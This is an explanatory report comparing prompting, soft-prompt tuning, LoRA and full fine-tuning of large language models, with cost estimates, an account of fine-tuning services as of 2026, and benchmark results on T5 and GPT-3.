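# Tuning by gradients versus prompting in very large language models, and what training on reasoning chains has shown

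## What is the difference between writing a prompt, tuning a prompt and tuning the weights?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Developers first train it on a huge body of general text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a broad command of language but doesn't specialize it for any one task. There are three ways to steer it toward a particular task, such as sorting film reviews or working out how two people are related. In prompting, a person writes instructions and examples as input to the model. In prompt tuning, a training algorithm finds a prompt made of numbers, which need not correspond to any words. In tuning the weights, further training changes the model's own internal numbers, which are called weights.

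Researchers have compared these approaches since 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that could do many tasks from a written prompt alone. They have since turned to reasoning, asking whether a model can learn to work through a problem step by step reliably, without a person having to search for the right wording.

### From text to a prediction, and from an error to a change

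Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one an index number. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Press (2025) describes the next steps in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called an embedding. In GPT-3 an embedding has 12,288 numbers, and tokens with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, which multiply them by large matrices and mix information between positions in the text. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again for the next one. The numbers in the matrices and the embedding table are the model's weights, or parameters.

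If Florence is Gregorio's sister, Gregorio is Natasha's brother, and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, then Florence is also Betty's granddaughter. Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, and built their data with *CLUTRR* (2019), a benchmark of kinship questions in which each story has a new set of people.

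Suppose a model reads the story and gives the correct word, "granddaughter", a probability of 10%. The loss measures how bad that prediction is. Language models normally use the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, which is 2.3 for a probability of 10%, 0.7 for 50% and zero for certainty. Computing the prediction and its loss is called the forward pass. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook from Leiden University, describes the backward pass that follows, in which backpropagation carries the error from the output back through the layers. This gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Together, these rates form the gradient. Training then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight is 0.50, its rate is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48.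 One step changes the model very little, so training repeats the process over many examples.

Backpropagation can compute the gradient for any number the loss depends on, including the input vectors. Tuning a prompt and tuning the weights differ mainly in which of those numbers the person running the training chooses to update.

### Three routes to "granddaughter"

Prompting changes only the input text. In few-shot prompting, a person puts a handful of solved examples before the new problem, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples. For Florence, the prompt might open with "Anna is Bob's mother. Bob is Carl's brother. Who is Anna to Carl? Mother." A few more invented families follow, then Florence's, and the prompt ends where the answer belongs. If the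 model answers "sister", the person revises the prompt by adding an example with a grandmother in it, changing the order of the examples, or spelling out that the question asks what Florence is to Betty and not the reverse. This manual prompt design uses no gradients and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model is the same for anyone who uses it without the prompt.

Prompt tuning changes the input vectors. The model converts each token of a written prompt into an embedding, which has to be a row of its embedding table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, removed that restriction. They placed a short sequence of extra vectors, called a soft prompt, before the embedded input and let gradient descent move those vectors anywhere in the embedding space while every model weight stayed fixed. If the embedded question is a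 matrix X with n rows, one per token, and the soft prompt is a matrix P with p rows of the same width, the model receives the p + n rows of [P; X], and training updates only P.

To use this on kinship, one would collect many stories with known answers and start P off either at random or from the embeddings of relevant words such as "sister" and "grandson". Each story then goes through the model, and the error in the model's answer is passed back through the whole frozen network to adjust P. After training, Florence's story goes in with P before it and no written instructions. Nobody can proofread P as they would a written prompt. When Lester and colleagues looked for the words nearest to their learned vectors, they often found the answer labels they had started from, but they could not otherwise interpret the prompts.

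The remaining method changes the weights. Full fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on examples of the task and updates every weight. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the objective as a sum, over all examples and all tokens of the desired output, of the log-probability of each token given the input and the output tokens before it. Maximising that sum is the same as minimising the loss above. After training on enough kinship stories, the model should answer "granddaughter" to the bare question, because the weights now contain the rules or something that works like them. Brown and colleagues report that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

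Hu and colleagues designed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to get the effect of fine-tuning while training far fewer numbers. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W₀ that it adapts and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, so a layer that computed W₀x now computes W₀x + BAx. A square matrix of width 12,288, the size in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A together hold 98,304 if their thin side is four numbers wide. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B. After training, one can add BA into W₀ and run the model at its normal speed. Soft prompts and LoRA both train very few numbers, but both need a backward pass through the full network, which takes a lot of computation at GPT-3's size.

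In practice these methods overlap. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a training pipeline of pretraining, fine-tuning and then further training on human preferences, all before any user types a prompt. People who prompt a commercial model in 2026 are nearly always using one that its maker has already tuned, and some of a good prompt's apparent effect comes from that earlier training.

### Reasoning chains

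The question about Florence takes two inferences. A model that answers immediately has to make both while computing a single word. It can also write them out first: Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Gregorio is Betty's grandson; Florence is Gregorio's sister, so Florence is Betty's granddaughter. This intermediate text is a reasoning chain, or "chain of thought" in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Because the model adds every token it produces to its own input, it can use the result about Gregorio when it gets to Florence.

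Reasoning chains can be supplied in the prompt or in the training data. Wei and colleagues wrote eight arithmetic problems with worked solutions and put them before each new problem. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution shows that 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, then gives the answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the chain is part of the target output, so the loss covers every token of the steps as well as the answer.

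A symbolic reasoning chain is one whose steps follow fixed formal rules, so that a program can check each of them. The proofs of Gontier and colleagues are in English, but every step has the same form: since A is related to B in one way, and B to C in another, A is related to C in a third way. The proofs come in several formats, some working forwards from the facts and some backwards from the answer. To check a step, a program confirms that both premises come from the story or from another step of the proof, then looks up the relation between A and C in a table of kinship rules. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) gives a typical entry: the parent of a parent is a grandparent. Some of the benchmark's rules don't always hold in real families. For example, half-siblings can have different grandmothers, so the brother of a woman's granddaughter is not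 always her grandson.

A program can check only part of the tennis-ball chain. It can confirm that 5 + 6 = 11, but judging whether the sum fits the story about Roger takes reading comprehension. Symbolic chains are practical for training because a program can generate them in bulk, whereas Wei and colleagues point out that large sets of good written rationales are costly to make. But symbolic chains can be made only for tasks whose rules somebody can state.

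### Two kinds of test

A correct answer to the problem about Florence's family means little if the model saw that problem and its answer during training. Researchers therefore keep some problems out of training and use them as a test set. Usually the test set is in-distribution, meaning its problems are new but come from the same source as the training problems and have the same length and style. An out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ from the training problems in some systematic way. They may need more steps than any training problem, or they may be built or worded differently. Success on problems that need more steps is called length generalisation.

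Kinship questions make the distinction easy to control. Gontier and colleagues grade each problem by the number of facts in the story. A level-k problem has k facts about k + 1 people and takes k − 1 steps, so the Florence problem is level 3 and takes two steps. They trained on levels 2, 4 and 6 and tested on every level from 2 to 10. A fresh level-4 problem is in-distribution. Level 3 falls between lengths the model was trained on, and level 10 needs nine steps, while the longest training proof of this kind had five. They also measured the overlap between test and training material. At level 4, all of the individual facts and about half of the individual proof steps had appeared in training, but none of the complete proofs had, so a "new" problem here means a new combination of familiar parts.

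The wording of a problem can change while its logic stays the same. In one version of the same data, paid online workers retold the families' relationships in their own sentences, and Natasha's relation to Betty appears as "Betty likes picking berries with her son's daughter". A model that has learned little beyond the template sentences will do poorly on such wording.

The harder tests are needed because training rewards anything that predicts the answer. If most three-sentence stories in the training set happened to end in "granddaughter", a model could score well by counting sentences. That shortcut would work on an in-distribution test and fail elsewhere. Brown and colleagues warned that fine-tuned models' benchmark scores may therefore exaggerate their ability at the underlying task, and they counted the smaller risk of this as an advantage of few-shot prompting. With a prompted model,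 though, it is harder to tell whether a test is in-distribution. There is no task training set to compare it against, only the examples in the prompt and a pretraining corpus so large that it may contain the benchmark itself.

### Why people wanted an alternative to manual prompt design

The best-known complaint about prompting is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the results. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to judge others as positive or negative. Reordering the four examples moved accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. Part of the cause was that the model tended to repeat the last answer in the prompt. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative. A kinship prompt whose last example ends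 in "mother" could likewise bias the model toward answering "mother".

Larger and later models can still be sensitive to small changes in a prompt. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the examples in a prompt, testing 30 separators on a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU. The scores of three small open models from 2024 varied by 18 to 29 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the same year, scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?".

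Models that write a long reasoning chain before they answer look much steadier across prompts. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on 1,037 law-school admission questions under three prompts: a bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with one letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. That is good evidence for this sort of question, though three sensible prompts are a weaker test than 30 odd separators, and a model that gets almost everything right has little room to vary. For open-ended work, the prompt still seems to matter. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of that line of models, the later ones may not need carefully made examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

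Writing prompts also takes labour. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, complained of the "manual effort and guesswork" involved, and added that a phrasing that suits one model may not suit another. Their program searched for prompt words automatically, and the best string it found for judging film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which no person would have thought to try. Gradient methods still need labelled training examples, though. A program can label kinship puzzles, but most tasks need people to do the labelling.

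The last complaint was that prompts have limited room. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once. A kinship story with its question and answer uses perhaps 40, so about 50 would fit, and far fewer with the reasoning written out. The limit is now much higher. *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers* (2025) puts the largest context lengths at several million tokens, citing Google's Gemini 1.5. Long prompts still cost money because computation grows with the square of the input's length, as Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, and because the user pays for the examples again with every question. With training, the user pays for them only once. Gradient descent can work through any number of kinship stories in batches and store the result in a few vectors or in the weights.

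## Why is it costly to tune a model of GPT-3's size by gradients, and who can do it?

Running GPT-3 takes slightly more memory than its 175 billion weights occupy. Tuning every weight takes three or four times as much, because the machine also has to store a gradient, a set of running averages and the intermediate results of the forward pass. All of this must fit in the memory of GPUs, the processors that do the matrix multiplication, and one GPU holds only a fraction of the model. So the cost depends less on training time than on how many GPUs a person can get to work together.

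### Weights, gradients and running averages

GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB at two bytes each. Hu and colleagues, who designed LoRA at Microsoft, trained on NVIDIA's V100, a GPU with at most 32 GB of memory. It takes 11 of these GPUs just to load the model.

Hu and colleagues used Adam, the optimiser that most developers of language models favour. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares, and it takes smaller steps where the squares have been large. This makes training much steadier, but the averages have to stay in memory from one step to the next. At two bytes each, they add 700 GB, which makes 1.05 TB with the weights. The gradient is a fourth number per weight and brings the total to 1.4 TB.

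Hu and colleagues report that full fine-tuning of GPT-3 takes 1.2 TB of memory, which lies between those two totals. A likely reason is that a program does not need to hold the whole gradient at once. It can compute the gradient for one layer, update that layer and free the space before moving to the next.

Other recipes need more memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a widely used rule of thumb of 16 GB of GPU memory per billion weights, which is 128 GB for a model with 8 billion weights and would be 2.8 TB for GPT-3. The 16 bytes per weight are usually two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and four for each of Adam's two averages. The precise copy is needed because training changes weights by tiny amounts. Near 0.5, neighbouring two-byte numbers are a few ten-thousandths apart, so a weight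 of 0.5 that should fall by 0.0001 would round back to 0.5.

LoRA removes nearly all of this overhead. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers. With a thin side of four, B and A contain about 18.9 million numbers in total, and Adam's averages for them take roughly 75 MB instead of 700 GB. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA needs 350 GB of memory, which is the size of the frozen weights alone. This cuts the requirement by about 70%, but tuning still requires a machine that can hold GPT-3.

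### The activations, and how to avoid storing them

Tuning by gradients also takes memory that grows with the length of the text. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight w. The output changes with w at a rate of x, so the backward pass needs x to compute the gradient for w. Ordinary training therefore stores all the activations, the numbers that flow between and inside the layers, from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

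Storing one vector of 12,288 numbers per layer in GPT-3 takes about 2.4 MB for each token, or 4.8 GB for a full input of 2,048 tokens. This is a lower bound, because every layer also computes other vectors. The widest is inside the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues take it to be four times as wide as the layer, so storing it adds another 19 GB. A full-length text then needs about 24 GB, and a batch of eight needs about 190 GB, more than half the size of the model.

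Activation checkpointing reduces this memory but takes more time. The program saves only the input to each layer. When the backward pass reaches layer 60, for example, the program runs that layer forward again from its saved input, uses the results and discards them. This cuts the memory for one full-length text to about 5 GB. Saving the input of only every eighth layer cuts it to about 2.6 GB, with 0.6 GB for the saved inputs and 2 GB for the eight layers being recomputed at any moment.

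In a forward pass, each layer multiplies by its weight matrices once. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, because each layer must compute the gradient for its own weights and also pass the error down to the layer below. Full fine-tuning therefore takes about three times as much computation per token as a forward pass alone. Checkpointing adds another forward pass, which raises the total to about four times.

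By the same count, tuning a soft prompt saves less than one might expect. A soft prompt of 100 vectors has 1.2 million numbers, and Adam's averages for it fit in 5 MB. But the prompt enters at the bottom of the network and the error starts at the top, so the error has to pass back through all 96 layers to reach the prompt. Freezing the weights removes only the work of computing their gradients, which leaves about two of the three units. It also makes some activations unnecessary, because passing an error back through a frozen matrix requires only the matrix. The backward pass still needs activations for the steps in the attention and feed-forward blocks that are not plain matrix multiplications. Much the same is true of LoRA, since it adapts layers all the way down to the bottom of the network.

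### Speed and storage

On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 32.5 training tokens per second on each V100 GPU for full fine-tuning and 43.1 for LoRA. LoRA therefore took a quarter less time for the same tokens, whereas the rough count predicts a saving of a third. Some of the difference may come from the traffic between GPUs, which freezing does not speed up.

A dataset of 100,000 kinship stories, each 200 tokens long with its reasoning written out, would contain 20 million tokens. One pass over it would take about 171 GPU-hours with full fine-tuning and 129 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning needs at least 38 V100s to hold its 1.2 TB in memory. On 38 V100s, the pass would take about 4.5 hours with full fine-tuning and 3.4 with LoRA. Training commonly takes several passes, which multiplies these times.

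Neither figure is prohibitive, and cutting the time by a quarter is a modest gain. LoRA reduces the number of GPUs needed by much more. Li and colleagues judge full fine-tuning of models with billions of weights infeasible for individuals and small institutes, and memory is a large part of the reason.

LoRA reduces storage even more. Each fully tuned copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 GB, so a company that wanted one for each of 100 customers would need 35 TB. With LoRA, it stores GPT-3 once plus 35 MB per customer, about 354 GB in total. To switch customers, the company subtracts one customer's BA from the weights and adds another's.

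If the server has added one customer's update to the weights, it cannot process another customer's request in the same batch. It can instead keep the updates separate and apply the right one to each request, but this adds a little computation to every request.

Adapters, an older approach, slow the model down even after training. They are small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones, and although they add few calculations, the GPU has to do them one after another. Hu and colleagues tested them on GPT-2 medium, a model far smaller than GPT-3. For single requests, one adapter design lengthened a forward pass from 19.8 to 23.9 milliseconds, and another lengthened it to 25.8. With 32 requests in a batch, the delay was only 2% to 3%. Li and colleagues note that soft prompts also slow the model down after training, because their vectors take up positions in the input that the model has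 to process every time.

### Tuning on a compressed model

With LoRA, the frozen weights take up most of the memory, so the next saving came from compressing them. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, which the software rescales for each small block of weights. Full fine-tuning cannot work directly on weights this coarse because almost every small update would be rounded away. LoRA can, because its updates go into B and A, which stay at higher precision.

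This combination is called QLoRA. The program keeps the frozen weights at four bits, unpacks each matrix only while multiplying by it, and trains B and A as usual. This reduces the size of a model with 65 billion weights from 130 GB to about 33 GB, and Li and colleagues report that such a model can be tuned on a single 48 GB GPU. They also report that a model with 7 billion weights fits on a 24 GB consumer card. A model of GPT-3's size would take about 88 GB, which one or two large GPUs could hold, although the activations need additional memory.

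Unpacking the compressed weights takes time, and rounding them makes the frozen model slightly worse before training starts. LoftQ, a later variant, starts B and A at values that cancel part of the rounding error. Even with compression, the backward pass still has to go through every layer.

### Tuning a chain of several model calls

Many applications run the model several times to produce one answer. To answer the question about Florence, one call might turn a loosely worded story into a list of relationships, another might work out the answer from that list, and a third might check it. Ideally, one would tune the whole chain end to end. The error in the final answer would pass back through the checking and solving calls to the call that read the story, and tuning would adjust each call to work with the others.

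The text between the calls prevents this. Suppose the reading call processes the phrase "her son's daughter" in the story about Betty, gives "granddaughter" a probability of 60% and "daughter" 40%, and passes on "granddaughter". If training raises the 60% to 61%, the solving call receives the same word and the final answer doesn't change, so the rate of change is zero. If training pushes the probability below 50%, the word switches at once, and there is no rate of change at that point. Either way, backpropagation gets nothing it could use to improve the reading call. Random sampling doesn't help, because the output is still one word or another.

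The simplest way around the problem is to give each call its own target text and tune the calls separately, much as supervised fine-tuning on reasoning chains does within a single call. But somebody then has to write the intermediate texts and decide in advance what makes a good one.

**Continuous relaxations** give the next call an average of all 50,000 embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the embedding of the chosen word, "granddaughter". Raising the probability of "granddaughter" from 60% to 61% then shifts the average slightly, so the gradient can pass through. But 60% "granddaughter" plus 40% "daughter" is a vector the model never received in pretraining, so the tuned chain may behave differently when it goes back to real words.

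A setting called the temperature controls how sharp the blend is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the blend stays at 60 to 40. At 0.1, it becomes about 98 to 2, close to a real word. At 0.01, it is effectively a real word, and the gradient has vanished again. Choosing the temperature is therefore a compromise between a useful gradient and a realistic input.

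Relaxation also takes a lot of time and memory. When the tokens of a text are given in advance, the GPU can process them all in parallel. With blended tokens, the input at each position depends on the output at the previous one, so the error has to travel back through the text one token at a time. For 500 generated tokens in a model with 96 layers, that path is 48,000 layers long. The program also needs the activations of every call in the chain. Checkpointing saves memory but takes more time, and it doesn't reduce the gap between real words and blended tokens. The method requires the weights of every model in the chain, so it can't be used on a chain with a calculator or a commercial model in the middle.

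Score-function estimates need no gradient through the later calls. The program samples a text from the reading call, runs the rest of the chain, and scores the final answer. It then changes the reading call's weights to make that text more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad. The gradient of the expected score R is the average of (R − b) times the gradient of log p(text), where p is the probability that the model gave to the text and b is a baseline, such as the average score so far. The rest of the chain can be anything that produces a score, because the estimate uses only the value of R.

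Gradient estimates from sampled runs are noisy. Suppose the chain succeeds only if the reading call writes "granddaughter", which it does 60% of the time. The true gradient for the raw score that the model gives this word is 0.24. Without a baseline, a single run gives an estimate of 0.4 if the chain succeeds and 0 if it fails. These estimates average to the true gradient, but it takes about 67 runs to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the true value. With a baseline of 0.6, the estimates are 0.16 for success and 0.36 for failure, and about 17 runs are enough.

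That is one decision about one word. A call that writes hundreds of tokens makes hundreds of decisions, and one score at the end is not enough to tell which of them mattered, so real chains need many more runs. Each run requires generating text with every model in the chain. Outcome reinforcement learning uses the same estimate, and its rollouts require the same computation.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

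All of these methods need the weights, or a company that has the weights and will do the training. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but for years it sold tuning as a service. Customers uploaded examples, OpenAI ran the training, and customers then paid to use the tuned model.

OpenAI is now closing that service in steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped taking training jobs from organisations that had never run one. From 2 July it also refused organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Their existing tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the underlying models, and it plans to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes one of these in the first days of January will therefore be able to use it for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees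 to sell dedicated capacity for longer. OpenAI had already retired tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano and davinci-002, the base model that replaced the original GPT-3, on 23 October 2026, under the timetable in its *Deprecations*.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra at the top of the range, but the newest models open to tuning dated from April 2025. Tuning GPT-4.1 cost $25 per million training tokens. The tuned model then cost 50% more to use than the ordinary one, at $3 instead of $2 per million input tokens and $12 instead of $8 per million output tokens.

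OpenAI explained its decision to end self-serve fine-tuning in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones did, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require tuning. OpenAI had changed its position quickly. Sawers points out that its 2025 guide for businesses had compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and fine-tuning to a tailored one.

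The reason is plausible, but it covers only instructions and formats, which a clear prompt can most easily supply. It doesn't show that a prompt can replace training where a model lacks a skill. Sawers reports a comment by Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss said that a few companies with their own machine-learning teams and GPUs are training models more than ever, while most developers now leave the model unchanged and improve the prompts, tools and tests around it.

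### Other companies' services

Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, gives its customers somewhat longer. In February 2026 it said it would run tuned GPT-4o models until 31 March 2027, and tuned GPT-4.1 models until a year after training on GPT-4.1 ends (Microsoft, 2026). New customers had to start by 31 March 2026.

Google still lets customers tune its closed Gemini models on their own examples, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains. The models available for tuning in June 2026 included Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). Google will also tune its open Gemma 4 models for customers, up to a version with 31 billion weights, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open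 models*.

Anthropic offers much less. Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest model of 2024, became tunable through Amazon's cloud that November. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described this as the only managed service for tuning any Claude model. CallSphere's *Anthropic Claude Fine-Tuning Patterns on Amazon Bedrock (2026)* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic's own API still did not offer tuning and Claude Haiku on Amazon remained the only route.

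Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They supply examples, can usually adjust a few settings, and get back a tuned model to query. They cannot use their own soft prompts, because these services accept only tokens or files, not vectors.

### Tinker and the open-weight models

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and tune them, but the largest of these models are several times the size of GPT-3, so tuning them takes even more memory. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched a service called Tinker to deal with this problem. The user writes the training program and controls the data and the loss, while Tinker runs the heavy computation on its own GPUs.

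Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four functions that a user's program can call to generate text from the model, compute gradients with forward and backward passes, update the weights, and save the training state. The user decides what happens between these calls, so the same service can handle both supervised fine-tuning and score-function estimates. It trains LoRA updates, which suit a shared service because many customers can in principle use one copy of the frozen weights.

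According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the largest model on offer when the company ended the waiting list in December 2025 was Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights and comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. By mid-November 2026, the largest was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion. The prices below come from Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, except for OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1. The last column is the cost of one pass over the 20 million tokens of kinship stories.

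| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Price per million training tokens | One pass over 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $640 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | $4.84 | $97 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | $5.61 | $112 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | $1.50 | $30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.74 | $15 |
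| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | $0.74 | $15 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | unpublished | unpublished | $25.00 | $500 |

A model with 117 billion weights costs the same to train as one with 4 billion because the larger one is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few of them. All the weights take up memory, but only the active ones take up computing time, and Thinking Machines charges for these models by their active weights. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its weights for every token, so it had more active weights than any model on the list, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. The price also rises with the length of the texts. Training Kimi K2.6 on texts of up to 128,000 tokens costs $15.40 per million tokens, about three times the price for texts of up to 32,000.

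At these prices, the computation for a modest dataset costs less than the labour of preparing it, and Thinking Machines Lab has begun to hand some of that labour to models. *Inkling* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the company asked its own open-weight model, Inkling, to tune itself never to use the letter "e", which the company says prompting alone cannot reliably achieve. Inkling wrote the test and the training data, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. This is a toy task, and the company has a reason to favour tuning because it sells it, just as OpenAI now has a reason to favour prompts. Still, it is a clear example of a behaviour that can be requested in one short sentence but that a model can fail to produce until it is trained to.

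In a later demonstration, Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, tuned the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5-4B. Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training recipes and corrected its own mistakes. According to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), this took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426, and the tuned model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower than before. At Tinker's price for Qwen3.5-4B, $426 would buy nearly 580 million training tokens, so much of the money probably went on trial runs and Inkling's own work rather than the final training run.

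## How do learned prompts and small weight updates compare with hand-written prompts?

On the one task where researchers ran every method on GPT-3, every form of tuning beat a short written prompt by a wide margin when given a thousand labelled examples. With only a hundred, LoRA still did much better than the written prompt, but a soft prompt did slightly worse than six examples in plain text. LoRA usually matches full fine-tuning if it is set up carefully.

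### What each method trains

Prompt tuning trains only the soft prompt P, which has p vectors of d numbers each, where d is the width of the model's embeddings. This gives p × d numbers to learn. The largest model that Lester and colleagues used has embeddings 4,096 numbers wide, so a five-vector prompt has 20,480 numbers and a 100-vector prompt has about 410,000.

Each layer transforms the soft prompt's vectors, so training controls only their starting values. Prefix tuning, introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), replaces what the model computes at the prompt's positions with trained vectors in every layer. Layer l receives (s₁ˡ, …, s_pˡ, x₁ˡ, …, x_nˡ), where the x's come from the layer below and each layer has its own s's. A network with L layers then has L × p × d numbers to learn, about 1.2 million per position for GPT-3.

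Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, point out that a soft prompt can copy any written prompt by using the embeddings of its words, and a prefix can copy any soft prompt by using the vectors the model would compute from it in each layer. Written prompts cannot copy every soft prompt, nor can soft prompts copy every prefix.

In LoRA, the rank r is the length of the shorter side of B and A. Hu and colleagues multiply BA by α/r, where α is a constant that sets the size of the update. Adapting M square matrices of width d takes 2 × M × d × r trainable parameters. For GPT-3, with two matrices adapted in each of 96 layers, that is 4.7 million at rank 1 and 37.7 million at rank 8.

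### Soft prompts on T5

Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on T5, a family of Google models whose largest, T5-XXL, has 11 billion weights. They trained a separate prompt for 30,000 steps on each of the eight English tasks in SuperGLUE, which include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to.

T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text full of special marker tokens, so it had never continued a natural passage. Lester and colleagues therefore trained all its weights for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text before freezing them. They did this once and used the same frozen model for every task.

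Soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed with size and closed at 11 billion weights. The prompts that matched fine-tuning had 100 vectors. Length mattered little on T5-XXL, the 11-billion-weight model, where even a single vector gave strong results, so the five-vector prompt with its 20,480 numbers would probably have come close. The scores may be slightly too high, because Lester and colleagues chose when to stop training each prompt using the same questions on which they report results.

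Lester and colleagues also compared their results with GPT-3's. Few-shot GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, and fully fine-tuned T5-XXL scored 89.3. The 17.5-point gap doesn't measure what training adds to a given model, because GPT-3 also has 16 times as many weights, a different architecture and different pretraining. When they gave GPT-3's written prompts to T5, it did far worse than GPT-3 models of similar size, which suggests that training accounts for the whole gap and perhaps more. But those prompts were written for GPT-3, and T5 might have done better with its own.

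Soft prompts had an advantage over full fine-tuning when the test questions came from a new source. After training on questions about Wikipedia passages, T5-XXL scored about 95 on such questions with either method. On questions about school textbooks, it scored 66.8 with a soft prompt and 54.3 with full fine-tuning. The gaps on five other question sets were under two points, and full fine-tuning scored higher on two of them. A likely reason for the textbook result is that soft prompts leave the model's weights frozen, so the weights can't pick up the quirks of the training dataset.

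### Every method on GPT-3

Hu and colleagues ran all the methods on the same model, the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. In WikiSQL, the model writes a database query to answer an English question, and the score is the percentage of queries that match the reference. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SAMSum, it summarizes a chat, and the score measures how many words the summary shares with one written by a person.

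| Method | Numbers trained | WikiSQL | MultiNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| Soft prompt | 3.2 million | 63.1 | 88.6 | 48.3 |
| Prefix tuning | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| LoRA, smaller | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

Results on WikiSQL vary by about half a point between runs, so LoRA's 74.0 is level with full fine-tuning's 73.8. LoRA's two-point lead on MultiNLI is well outside the usual variation of 0.1 points there. The soft prompt nearly matched full fine-tuning on MultiNLI but scored more than 10 points lower on WikiSQL.

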